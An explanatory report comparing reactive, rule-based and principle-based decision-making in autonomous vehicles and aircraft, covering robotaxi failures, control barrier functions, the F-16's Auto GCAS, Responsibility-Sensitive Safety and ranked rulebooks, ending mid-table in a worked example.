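# Reactive, rule-based and principle-based designs for autonomous systems, and how they behave in unexpected conditions

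## The three families and the terms used to compare them

An autonomous system is a machine that makes and carries out its own decisions without human supervision. Driverless taxis are the best-known example, and some aircraft, ships and robots are nearly autonomous. No designer can foresee everything such a machine will meet. Engineers can build it to react to sensor readings within fixed limits, give it explicit rules, or give it general principles to reason from when no rule covers the situation. A single aircraft with a human pilot combines all three approaches.

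In level flight, the autopilot holds the aircraft steady by repeatedly comparing the measured heading and height with the desired ones and moving the control surfaces to reduce the difference. It does this without any description of what lies ahead. If another aircraft approaches on a crossing course, the rules of the air determine which one gives way. If the engines fail over a city, the autopilot cannot restore thrust and no rule specifies where to land, so the pilot relies on airmanship, a trained judgement about what matters most and what the aircraft can still do.

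*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides decision-making into three layers, called reactions, rules and principles, and takes an example of each from aviation. The reactions layer, like an autopilot, consists of low-level feedback between the machine and its environment. The rules layer, like the rules of the air, describes required behaviour in symbolic form, so that a program can apply the rules one by one. The principles layer, like airmanship, holds general aims, often with priorities among them. It prescribes no particular action, and the machine uses it only in exceptional situations that no regulation covers.

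A diagram in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021) links each layer to a different expectation about the surroundings. It links reactions to an operating envelope, the set of states (such as speeds and distances) within which engineers have shown a controller to stay safe, and to a continuous model of the expected environment, in which quantities such as wind speed vary smoothly. Rules are linked to regulations and a discrete set of anticipated scenarios, such as a red light or an aircraft converging from the right. Principles are linked to situations that nobody expected or could have expected. Designers therefore need less foresight at each higher layer, but they also specify less about what the machine will do.

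Fisher and colleagues present the three families as layers of one framework, and a capable machine would use all three. They avoid the word "architecture" because robotics already has a different three-layer architecture, and because a real machine's software may not divide into the same layers. For example, one program may do the work of two layers.

The framework classifies decisions, so classifying a whole machine requires a further convention, which is to go by the layer that determines its action in unexpected conditions. In a reactive design, sensor readings drive actions directly through feedback in all conditions, with little or no deliberation. A rule-based design applies explicit, written rules to a world model, the system's internal description of what is around it and what will happen next. A principle-based design uses general aims and priorities to choose an action where no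 rule settles the case. A car programmed with the whole traffic code that brakes to a halt whenever the code doesn't cover a situation is still rule-based, because halting in those situations is itself a rule that somebody wrote in advance.

Fisher and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car whose lane is blocked by an obstacle. The oncoming lane is clear, but the law forbids driving on the wrong side of the road. A rule-based car waits unless its makers foresaw the case and wrote an exception. A principle-based car can weigh the purpose of the law against the disadvantages of waiting, and may drive around the obstacle.

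An observer cannot always tell from a system's behaviour which layer produced it. A car may break the speed limit because its information about the limit is wrong, or because it has worked out that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid a crash. Fisher and colleagues argue that certification, in which an independent body checks that a system complies with regulations, sometimes has to consider why a machine acted as well as what it did. They note that speeding to avoid a crash may still be unlawful. When they wrote, German law did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations, on the ground that nobody should endanger one person to save another.

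### Four kinds of unexpected condition

Makers of road vehicles record some of their expectations in an operational design domain, which sets out the outside conditions the system is designed for. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), these include limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a driverless vehicle that runs only inside a defined area, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. A vehicle at level 5 on the industry's scale of automation has an unlimited domain.

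The domain describes the outside world, while the operating envelope covers the states a controller can manage. A car that follows too closely on a dry afternoon may have left its envelope without leaving its domain. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for example by returning control to a human driver.

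Many unexpected conditions occur well inside the domain, however. An unexpected condition is any situation the designers did not anticipate, or one in which their assumptions or rules fail or conflict. These conditions can be divided into four kinds, each of which causes a different part of the machine to fail.

A system's physical assumptions can be wrong. Ordinary driving control relies on the tyres gripping and the road surface being where it appears to be, and neither is true in deep water. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that in 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, issued a recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets.

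An object or event can also be missing from the world model. In July 2026 Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled more than a hundred vehicles because they failed to identify smoke; one had driven into an active emergency. Better rules about smoke would not have helped a car that did not detect it. The two kinds can lead to the same error. A car may enter a flood because its world model contains no water, or because the model contains water but the software misjudges the depth. These problems need different repairs.

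In other cases the machine perceives the scene correctly, but its rules have a gap or conflict. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the everyday example of a police officer waving traffic through against the signal. Fisher and colleagues describe a more dangerous case, in which a drone is about to crash near an unpopulated area surrounded by a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. If the drone obeys the boundary, it will come down among people. The better course is to tell air traffic control that it will cross the boundary, and then cross it.

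It can be hard to tell from a system's behavior whether it failed to detect an object or had no rule for it. In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator wrote to driverless-car companies that some cars had been driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and traffic cones and obstructing ambulances, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). A car that drives past a flare may have done so for either reason.

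The last kind is a fault in the machine, in surroundings that may be ordinary. At the end of March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and did not elaborate. Nobody was hurt, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reported that some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Faults of this sort can affect many vehicles at once, which human drivers' mistakes rarely do.

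Regulators use a coarser scheme. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, which accompanies the new United Nations rules on automated driving, treats performance in nominal, critical and failure situations separately. It has no separate categories for floods, unseen smoke or contradictory signals, where the choice between reactions, rules and principles matters most.

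### Predictability, coverage and assurability

Predictability is how well an informed outsider can say beforehand what the system will do in a given situation. Videos from a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed Waymo cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, so anyone who knew the rule would have expected them to keep moving, if slowly. The company, quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), explained that the cars occasionally ask remote staff to confirm what they should do, and that the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came late. The rule was public and simple, but to predict this behaviour an outsider would also have needed to know when a car asks for help and how many staff were there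 to reply.

Coverage is the share of situations encountered in use that the system handles acceptably. On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The Los Angeles Times reported that people also had to move more than 60 of the cars out of the way, some of which had been blocking first responders. These figures don't give a percentage, since one counts crossings and the other counts vehicles, but they show that "acceptably" has to mean more than avoiding collisions, because a stationary car can hold up a fire engine without hitting anyone. Streetsblog USA cites an insurance-industry study in which Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and points out that such figures leave out blocked bike lanes and obstructed emergency crews.

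Assurability is how far a system's safety can be shown with evidence an independent assessor would accept. It is distinct from safety because a system may have an excellent record that nobody can explain or guarantee. The first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, adopted by a UN forum in June 2026, require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, using evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft of those rules also relied on a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) adds that the manufacturer must describe the operational design domain, including road types,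 speed limits, weather and lighting.

These criteria can conflict. If a developer cannot demonstrate enough safety within the defined conditions, the University of York guidance suggests restricting the conditions further, which makes the system easier to assure but reduces its coverage. The daylight shuttle limited to 25 miles per hour is easier to assure than a taxi that runs all night in the rain, but it is less useful. Fisher and colleagues give the extreme example of an automated air traffic controller that guarantees an airspace free of conflicts by grounding every aircraft. Its behavior would be easy to predict and its safety trivial to prove. They therefore want regulators to specify how much traffic a system must handle, as well as what it must never do.

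### Where the layers came from

Roboticists faced the problem of unexpected conditions decades before developers of driverless taxis did. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most robots built until about 1985 used a scheme called sense-plan-act. Sensors fed a world model, a planner used the model and a goal to make a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan step by step, with information flowing only in that direction. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if one step had an unforeseen result, the robot performed the later steps in the wrong circumstances. Gat mentions "running researcher syndrome", the need to chase a robot that has made a wrong turn and press its emergency stop.

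*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divided the problem differently, into levels of competence. The first was avoiding contact with objects, followed by wandering without hitting anything, then exploring, and eventually reasoning about how objects behave. Each level had its own layer of simple machinery running from sensors to motors. A higher layer could suppress the outputs of a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so the robot still did something sensible if the higher layer failed to produce a result in time. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture.

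Subsumption worked very well for moving about without collisions but less well for longer tasks. The most ambitious of these robots, Herbert, fetched soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record of it completing the whole task flawlessly. Robots that relied on current sensor readings were also misled by sensor errors. An ultrasonic pulse can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return, and a robot with no memory of the wall will drive into it. Subsumption let higher-level behaviours override lower ones, but Gat quotes a critic, Hartley, who found that lower-level behaviours should sometimes override the higher ones.

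Around 1990, at least three groups working more or less independently arrived at similar compromises. Their robots had a fast feedback controller, a slow planner, and a sequencer between them that chose which feedback behaviour to run next. Gat thought there were three components because each handles time differently. The controller keeps almost no stored information, the sequencer remembers the past, and the planner, which he calls the deliberator, makes predictions about the future. Fisher and colleagues did not want readers to confuse this architecture with their own framework. Its layers differ in memory and speed, and a deliberator that spends a minute planning an ordinary route is not reasoning from principles in their sense.

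*Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) offers a closer parallel from the study of human operators. It distinguishes three levels of human performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly without conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour follows a stored procedure that a familiar situation calls up. When the situation is unfamiliar and no procedure fits, people have to move to knowledge-based behaviour, in which they state the goal explicitly, consider different plans, and test them by trial and error or in their heads, using a mental model of how the system works. Rasmussen's top level therefore requires an understanding of causes, whereas the principles layer supplies priorities, and the pilot without engines needs both.

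Rasmussen also stressed how hard it is to move to the top level. He drew on testimony to Congress by operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had suffered a serious accident in 1979 that no written procedure covered. One operator explained that the instruments were made for the emergencies the designers had anticipated, and that in other emergencies the readings could mislead the crew. He had interpreted a gauge using an emergency procedure written for a different kind of accident. Another said that the crew had several possible procedures in view and were still trying to determine which one to follow.

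## Reactive control inside a fixed operating envelope

A reactive controller runs the same short calculation on its latest sensor readings many times a second, whatever is happening around it. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, it never has to choose between procedures.

### Feedback and invariant sets

A car's cruise control uses the same kind of feedback loop as an autopilot. The controller subtracts the measured speed from the speed the driver has set, multiplies the difference by a fixed number, called the gain, and adjusts the throttle by the result. It then repeats the cycle with a new speed reading. If the car climbs a hill, its speed drops, the difference grows and the throttle opens further. The controller contains no description of hills, and it would respond the same way to a headwind or a heavy trailer. A feedback loop can therefore correct for disturbances that nobody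 listed in advance, as long as they affect the quantity it measures and the engine is strong enough to counter them.

To find out when a loop is safe, engineers describe the machine's state as a list of numbers, such as position, speed and heading, and ask which states the controller can cope with. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no limit at the moment from safe states, from which the machine can go on respecting its limits. A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but its state is unsafe because no brakes can stop it in time.

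The mathematical form of this idea is the invariant set. A set of states is forward invariant under a particular controller if the machine, once inside the set, never leaves it. The set is control invariant if at least one controller can keep the machine inside it using the machine's actual brakes, engine and steering. An operating envelope that has been proven safe in this way is an invariant set. The proof covers every path the machine could take within the set, so engineers don't have to list scenarios and test them one by one.

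### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function turns the idea of an invariant set into a check on each command. Engineers choose a function h(x) that gives every state x a number, which is zero or positive for safe states and negative for unsafe ones. The number works as a safety margin. A command is permitted if it satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a function that equals zero at zero and rises with h. When the margin is large, the command may use it up quickly. As the margin shrinks, the permitted rate of loss shrinks too, and when h reaches zero the margin may not fall any further. A machine that starts in a safe state and obeys the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

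According to *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021), h is a barrier function only if, at every safe state, some available command satisfies the inequality. A margin does not qualify if satisfying the inequality would require stronger brakes than the car has.

A safety filter applies the check during operation. It sits between the main controller and the motors or brakes. In each cycle, it finds the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested, usually by minimising the squared difference between the two. A request that already satisfies the inequality passes through unchanged. For most vehicle models, the calculation is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve fast enough to repeat in every cycle. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed this method with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based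 Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*.

The filter checks only the requested command and the state, so the command can come from a human, a conventional planner or a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. This makes the system much easier to assure, because nobody has to prove anything about the most complicated part of the machine.

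This kind of safety doesn't guarantee progress. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that the filter can create unwanted resting points where the machine settles. A robot may stop in front of an obstacle between it and its goal while satisfying every safety condition.

### A stopping-distance example

A vehicle travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and can detect obstacles up to 15 m ahead. Its brakes take 0.2 s to respond and then slow it at 5 m/s². It covers 2 m during the delay and another v²/2b = 100/10 = 10 m while braking, where v is the speed and b the braking rate. The total is 12 m, so the vehicle can stop 3 m short of any stationary obstacle that comes into range.

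That spare distance can serve as the barrier function. If d is the distance to the obstacle, then

h = d − 0.2v − v²/2b,

and h = 3 when an obstacle appears at 15 m. With an acceleration a, the margin changes at a rate of −v − a(0.2 + v/b), or −10 − 2.2a at this speed. Suppose the engineers have set α(h) equal to h. The filter then permits only commands for which −10 − 2.2a is at least −3, which means braking at 3.2 m/s² or harder. If the planner asks to hold its speed, the filter substitutes braking at 3.2. If the planner asks to brake at 4, the filter leaves the request alone. With α(h) equal to 4h, the vehicle could hold its speed for a moment longer, but it would have to brake harder afterwards. The choice of α decides how early the filter steps in.

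On a wet surface the same brakes may slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s². The braking distance rises to 16.7 m and the total to 18.7 m, which is more than the sensor range. Even if the vehicle detects an obstacle as soon as it comes into range and then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle at about 4.7 m/s. The software correctly calculates a margin of 3 m from the braking rate its designers supplied, but the true margin is −3.7 m. The guarantee fails because conditions no longer match the designers' assumptions, as happened with the robotaxis that drove into floods.

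To restore it, the vehicle has to slow from 11.3 m/s, the safe speed on the dry surface, to about 8.9 m/s, the solution of 0.2v + v²/6 = 15. A designer could impose the lower limit in all weather, but the vehicle would then be slower on dry days. Even that limit would be too high on ice, where the brakes slow the vehicle at less than 3 m/s².

### Reflexes without a world model

A barrier function needs a model of how the machine moves, but the subsumption robots that Brooks built in the 1980s did not. In the lowest layer of his 1986 design, the robot treated each object its sonar detected as a force pushing it away. It added up the forces and moved in the resulting direction, and a separate module stopped it if something was directly ahead. The next layer up made the robot wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so and combining it with the same repulsive forces.

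Reactive control suits places where the right action depends only on what is currently nearby. If a person walks across the robot's path, the echoes its sensors receive change, and the robot changes its movement in response. It needs no special provision for unexpected obstacles because it has no map or plan that they could make outdated.

Current sensor readings are not enough for long tasks. A robot sent to fetch a can has to keep track of what it has already done. It can tell some of this from its own body, such as whether its gripper is closed, but it cannot tell from sonar which rooms it has already searched. Designers also found the layers hard to extend. Hartley, quoted by Gat, found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers separately. A small change at the bottom could force them to redesign the whole controller.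 Simple reactions by separate machines can also combine badly, as those of trading programs did in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010.

Subsumption also lacked the safety proof that an invariant set provides. The evidence that the robots were safe came from watching them, which was acceptable for small machines in an office but would not be for a fighter jet.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

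The US Air Force has used an automatic system to stop F-16 fighters from hitting the ground since late 2014. These crashes involve undamaged aircraft whose pilots have lost consciousness under high acceleration, become disoriented or stopped paying attention to their height. They account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Earlier systems relied on warning the pilot, so they could not help an unconscious one.

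The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to escape at that moment and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights. The system does not intervene while the escape would still clear the ground by a set buffer. At the last moment, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it, according to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

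This trigger implicitly defines a set of safe states, those from which the escape manoeuvre still works. Auto GCAS is less purely reactive than a subsumption robot because its terrain map is a small world model. It still belongs in this family because it hardly deliberates. The map contains heights, and the F-16 version has a single manoeuvre. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that it also uses no machine learning.

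Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings and two radio calls from the instructor had no effect. As the instructor shouted a third time, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responded to the jet's position and motion, so it did not need to detect that the student was unconscious, and it would have done the same for a pilot who was disoriented or looking the wrong way.

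Avoiding a collision is the last of the system's three design priorities, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, according to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015). The designers used this ranking when they built the system, and the jet does not reason about it in flight. To do no harm, for example, the system switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, according to *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL project's guide to open-source versions of the technology. A wrong reading could make the system fly a healthy jet into the ground.

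The second priority matters in practice because pilots who are interrupted too often can turn Auto GCAS off, which removes its protection. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report that operators of civilian aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems that give too many false alarms.

To find out how long the system could wait before acting, the Air Force had test pilots fly towards terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The system has to act within what Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance budget", the time between the first moment when an automatic recovery would no longer annoy a pilot and the last moment when the strongest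 possible recovery would still clear the ground. Earlier designs based the trigger on height, regardless of how fast the aircraft was approaching the ground.

Acting this late leaves little room for error, and the designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash in the historical record, rather than all of them. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who gave the absence of false alarms as their main reason for trusting the system. The researchers also saw a danger that pilots who expect Auto GCAS to save them may fly more aggressively, while the system's design assumes that they will fly as they did before.

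Before the Air Force adopted the system, the test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Its record in service is good, although published figures are sparse. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (Altunkaya and Ozkol, 2025) reports that it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. The latest count, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, came from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division in December 2026 (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations* gave the same numbers in 2023, so either there have been no further rescues or nobody has updated the public total. A more telling result, from the FAA VAIL project, is that F-16s had no ground collisions of this type in the more than eight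 years after the Air Force installed the system.

Auto GCAS depends on the jet's mission computer for its data. After a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, a former instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) warned against assuming that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot, since it could not have acted if that computer had failed.

The design also needs changes for each type of aircraft. A fighter can escape almost any terrain by climbing steeply, but light aircraft climb poorly and turn tightly, so the civilian versions choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left and to the right. LeClair and colleagues tested one such version on 53 flights, using a commercially available autopilot. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the tests exposed critical deficiencies in its software.

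### Uncertain and learned dynamics

Every guarantee in this family depends on a model of how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from its model. Designers can partly address this by replacing the single prediction with a range. In the stopping example, they could allow for braking anywhere between 3 and 5 m/s², but the vehicle would then have to stay at or below 8.9 m/s even on dry roads.

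A second approach accepts a weaker guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the original safe set, so it may cross the intended boundary, but only by a limited amount. This is of little use unless the designers have left enough space between the boundary and any actual hazard, such as a wall.

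Reachability analysis handles the worst case by working backwards from the failure states to find every state from which a disturbance could force a failure, whatever the controller did. The remaining states form the largest set within which the controller can always prevent failure. The difficulty is that the amount of computing grows exponentially with the number of variables. If engineers divide each variable into 100 steps, a model with three variables has a million states to check, and a model with eight has ten million billion.

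Eight is the number of variables in the simplified aircraft model used by Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They avoided the full calculation by a method similar to the one in Auto GCAS. Their software, called Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along the simulated path as the value of h. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

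command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to zero when the margin is large and rises smoothly to 1 at the boundary. Blending takes much less computation than finding the permitted command closest to the pilot's, and it usually leaves the pilot some control, but the result may not be that closest command.

In September 2024 the team flew Guardrails on a modified F-16, in 14 tests over five flights. The pilot tried to break the limits, but the jet stayed between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. It also never crossed a virtual boundary on the map, even when the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it. Guardrails never commanded more than the permitted 4 g, but the measured acceleration exceeded that limit by fractions of a g because the jet's response to commands was more complicated than in the model. This was a mild version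 of the wet-road failure, and the team could have prevented it with a larger margin or a better model.

In the flights, the blending also made the jet bob up and down near an altitude limit when the pilot kept pushing against it. Giving Guardrails more control would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority near the limit.

Altunkaya and Ozkol used a barrier function to do the same task as Auto GCAS without repeatedly predicting the escape path. On a simulated F-16, their method recovered from 499 of 500 randomly chosen dives. The simulation doesn't test the most important assumption, which is that the real aircraft behaves like the simulated one.

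Engineers can also learn a model of the dynamics from data. For a road vehicle, this might mean estimating tyre grip while driving and adjusting the speed limit to match. The vehicle could then drive faster than a fixed worst-case limit allows, but the guarantee would depend on the accuracy of the estimate. Singletary and colleagues cite several studies that apply learned or data-driven barrier functions to fixed-wing aircraft, and note that none went beyond theory or simulation. A filter can already constrain a neural network that requests commands, because it checks each request against a model that engineers understand, but a filter whose own model is learned is much harder to justify.

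### Meaning, law and intent

A barrier function h is computed from physical quantities such as distance, speed and height, so it can't distinguish between scenes that have the same measurements but call for different actions. For example, h has the same value whether a person at the kerb is waiting for a bus or is a police officer signalling the car to stop. Designers can make a car treat the stop line as a wall whenever the light is red, but the feedback loop only controls the braking. Other software must recognise the light, apply the rule for red and detect when an officer is overriding it.

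Reactive designs cannot detect the operator's intent. Auto GCAS cannot distinguish an unconscious pilot from one who is diving at a target on purpose. Its designers therefore measured how late pilots are willing to pull up and made the system wait until after that point. This works because hardly any pilot intends to hit the ground. Few situations on a road have such a clear threshold, since a driver who edges across the centre line may be careless or may be making room for an ambulance.

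In the Guardrails tests, keeping the jet from crossing the virtual boundary against the pilot's commands was the right result, because the pilot was only testing the limit. But in the crashing-drone case described by Fisher and colleagues, a filter that enforced the boundary just as well would bring the drone down among people. To avoid this, the drone would need to represent what the boundary is for, what lies on each side of it and when crossing it is justified.

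## A model of the world plus explicit rules

A rule-based drone's world model could include the boundary and the people on either side of it, but the drone would cross in time only if its designers had written an exception for emergencies.

### From sensor readings to a chosen plan

A rule-based car repeats the same steps many times a second. Suppose it is approaching a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Its perception software combines camera images with distance measurements from radar and lidar, which uses laser pulses. The software identifies the bus, its flashing red lights and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. The car adds these to its world model, which gives each object a type, a position and a speed, and places it on a stored map of the lanes. The model also keeps information from one moment to the next, so a child who walks behind the bus can stay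 in the model while the cameras cannot see her.

Prediction software then estimates what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. It usually produces several possible paths for each road user and gives each path a probability. The child may wait at the kerb or run across the road, and the bus will probably stay where it is.

Next, the planner generates candidate plans, each with a path and a speed at every point along it. The car might stop before the bus, creep past it or change lanes. A rule checker compares each plan with the predicted movements of other road users, and rejects or penalises plans that break a rule. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on and to remain stopped, so the checker accepts only the plan to stop.

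If several plans pass, the planner chooses among them based on comfort and progress. Feedback controllers like the one in cruise control carry out the first fraction of a second of the chosen plan, then the cycle starts again with new readings. The sense-plan-act robots of the early 1980s followed a similar sequence, but far more slowly.

Engineers can record the output of each step, so after a mistake they can find out whether the car missed the stop arm, mispredicted what the bus would do or lacked a rule. But errors in one step also affect later steps. The rule checker has access only to the world model, so it will approve a plan to drive past the bus if the model contains no stop arm.

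### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Legislators write traffic law in ordinary language, but a rule checker needs conditions it can compute. Many researchers use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, including G (at every moment from now on), F (at some moment from now on) and U (until). The rule that a car facing a red light may not enter the intersection before the light turns green becomes

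G(red → (¬enter U green)),

where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Read strictly, this formula also requires the light to turn green eventually, which is beyond the car's control. Logicians have a weaker version of U that drops this requirement, but under the weaker version a car at a light stuck on red has to wait for ever.

Rules about quantities are harder to translate. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, uses a provision of the German traffic code as its example. Drivers must generally keep far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. In simplified form this is

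G(behind(car, other) → gap(car, other) ≥ d).

The translation omits "generally", and somebody has to supply a value for d. It also needs an exception for when another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short through no fault of the driver behind. A version by Maierhofer and colleagues (2020) allows that driver a short time to restore the gap. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes the four steps of Maierhofer and colleagues' method: extract the rule from the legal text, make it concrete, define the conditions it refers to, and assemble the formula.

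A formula of this kind can also measure how well a plan complies. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists this measure, called robustness, among the advantages of temporal logic. For the distance rule, robustness is the smallest value of the gap minus d over the plan. If d is 40 m, a plan with a smallest gap of 43 m has a robustness of 3 m, and a plan with a smallest gap of 38 m has a robustness of −2 m. A planner that cannot find a fully compliant plan can use robustness to choose the plan that breaks the rule by the least.

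The international collision regulations for ships have a convenient structure for this treatment. They define three kinds of encounter between power-driven vessels on the open sea (head-on, crossing and overtaking) and two kinds of duty, as *Staying on Spec* (2026) explains. A vessel must either give way or stand on, which means holding its course and speed. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) expresses three of the rules with a single template, which in simplified form is

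G(encounter → F[0,T](manoeuvre) ∧ F[0,2T](no collision course)),

where ∧ means "and" and the brackets give a time limit. Whenever an encounter persists, the vessel must make the required manoeuvre within a time T and be clear of the collision course within 2T. The regulations themselves ask for action "in ample time", so T is the researchers' choice.

### A formula for safe following distance

The best-known attempt to supply such numbers for road vehicles is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

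d = vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes the worst plausible case. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at bmax. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react and may be accelerating at up to a in the meantime, and it then brakes at bmin or harder. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

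Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s, and then needs another 441/8 = 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 m. The required distance is therefore about 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving, which matches the gap driving instructors commonly teach.

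If the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, its braking distance rises to 73.5 m and the required distance to about 58.8 m. In the worst case, a car that still keeps 40.4 m because its software assumes 4 m/s² will hit the stationary car in front at 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). As with the barrier functions, the proof holds only if the assumed braking rates are right.

The proof also does not determine which braking rates to assume. If both cars could be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², a gap of 12.8 m would be enough. If a car keeps a 40 m gap in heavy traffic, other drivers will move into it, and the car will have to drop back again. Choosing the rates means deciding how much road space and time to give up for protection against rare emergency stops, which is a decision for regulators as much as for engineers.

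RSS adds four rules to the one about following distance. A car must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that there would be no collisions if everyone complied. Since other people will not always comply, a car that obeys the rules could still be hit. They promise only that it will never cause a crash, which is why the name refers to responsibility.

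### Ranking the rules

Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the driverless-car company nuTonomy proposed rulebooks for these cases in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule in a rulebook gives every plan a violation score, which is zero if the plan complies. The designers then rank the rules in a partial order, which means some pairs can remain unranked. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

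Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car on a road with a solid centre line. The rulebook has three rules, against hitting people, crossing the line and braking uncomfortably hard. The rule against hitting people outranks the other two, and the designers have not ranked those two against each other. The planner finds four plans:

| Plan | Speed of impact with cyclist (m/s) | Distance over the line (m) | Braking beyond comfort limit (m/s²) |
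|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
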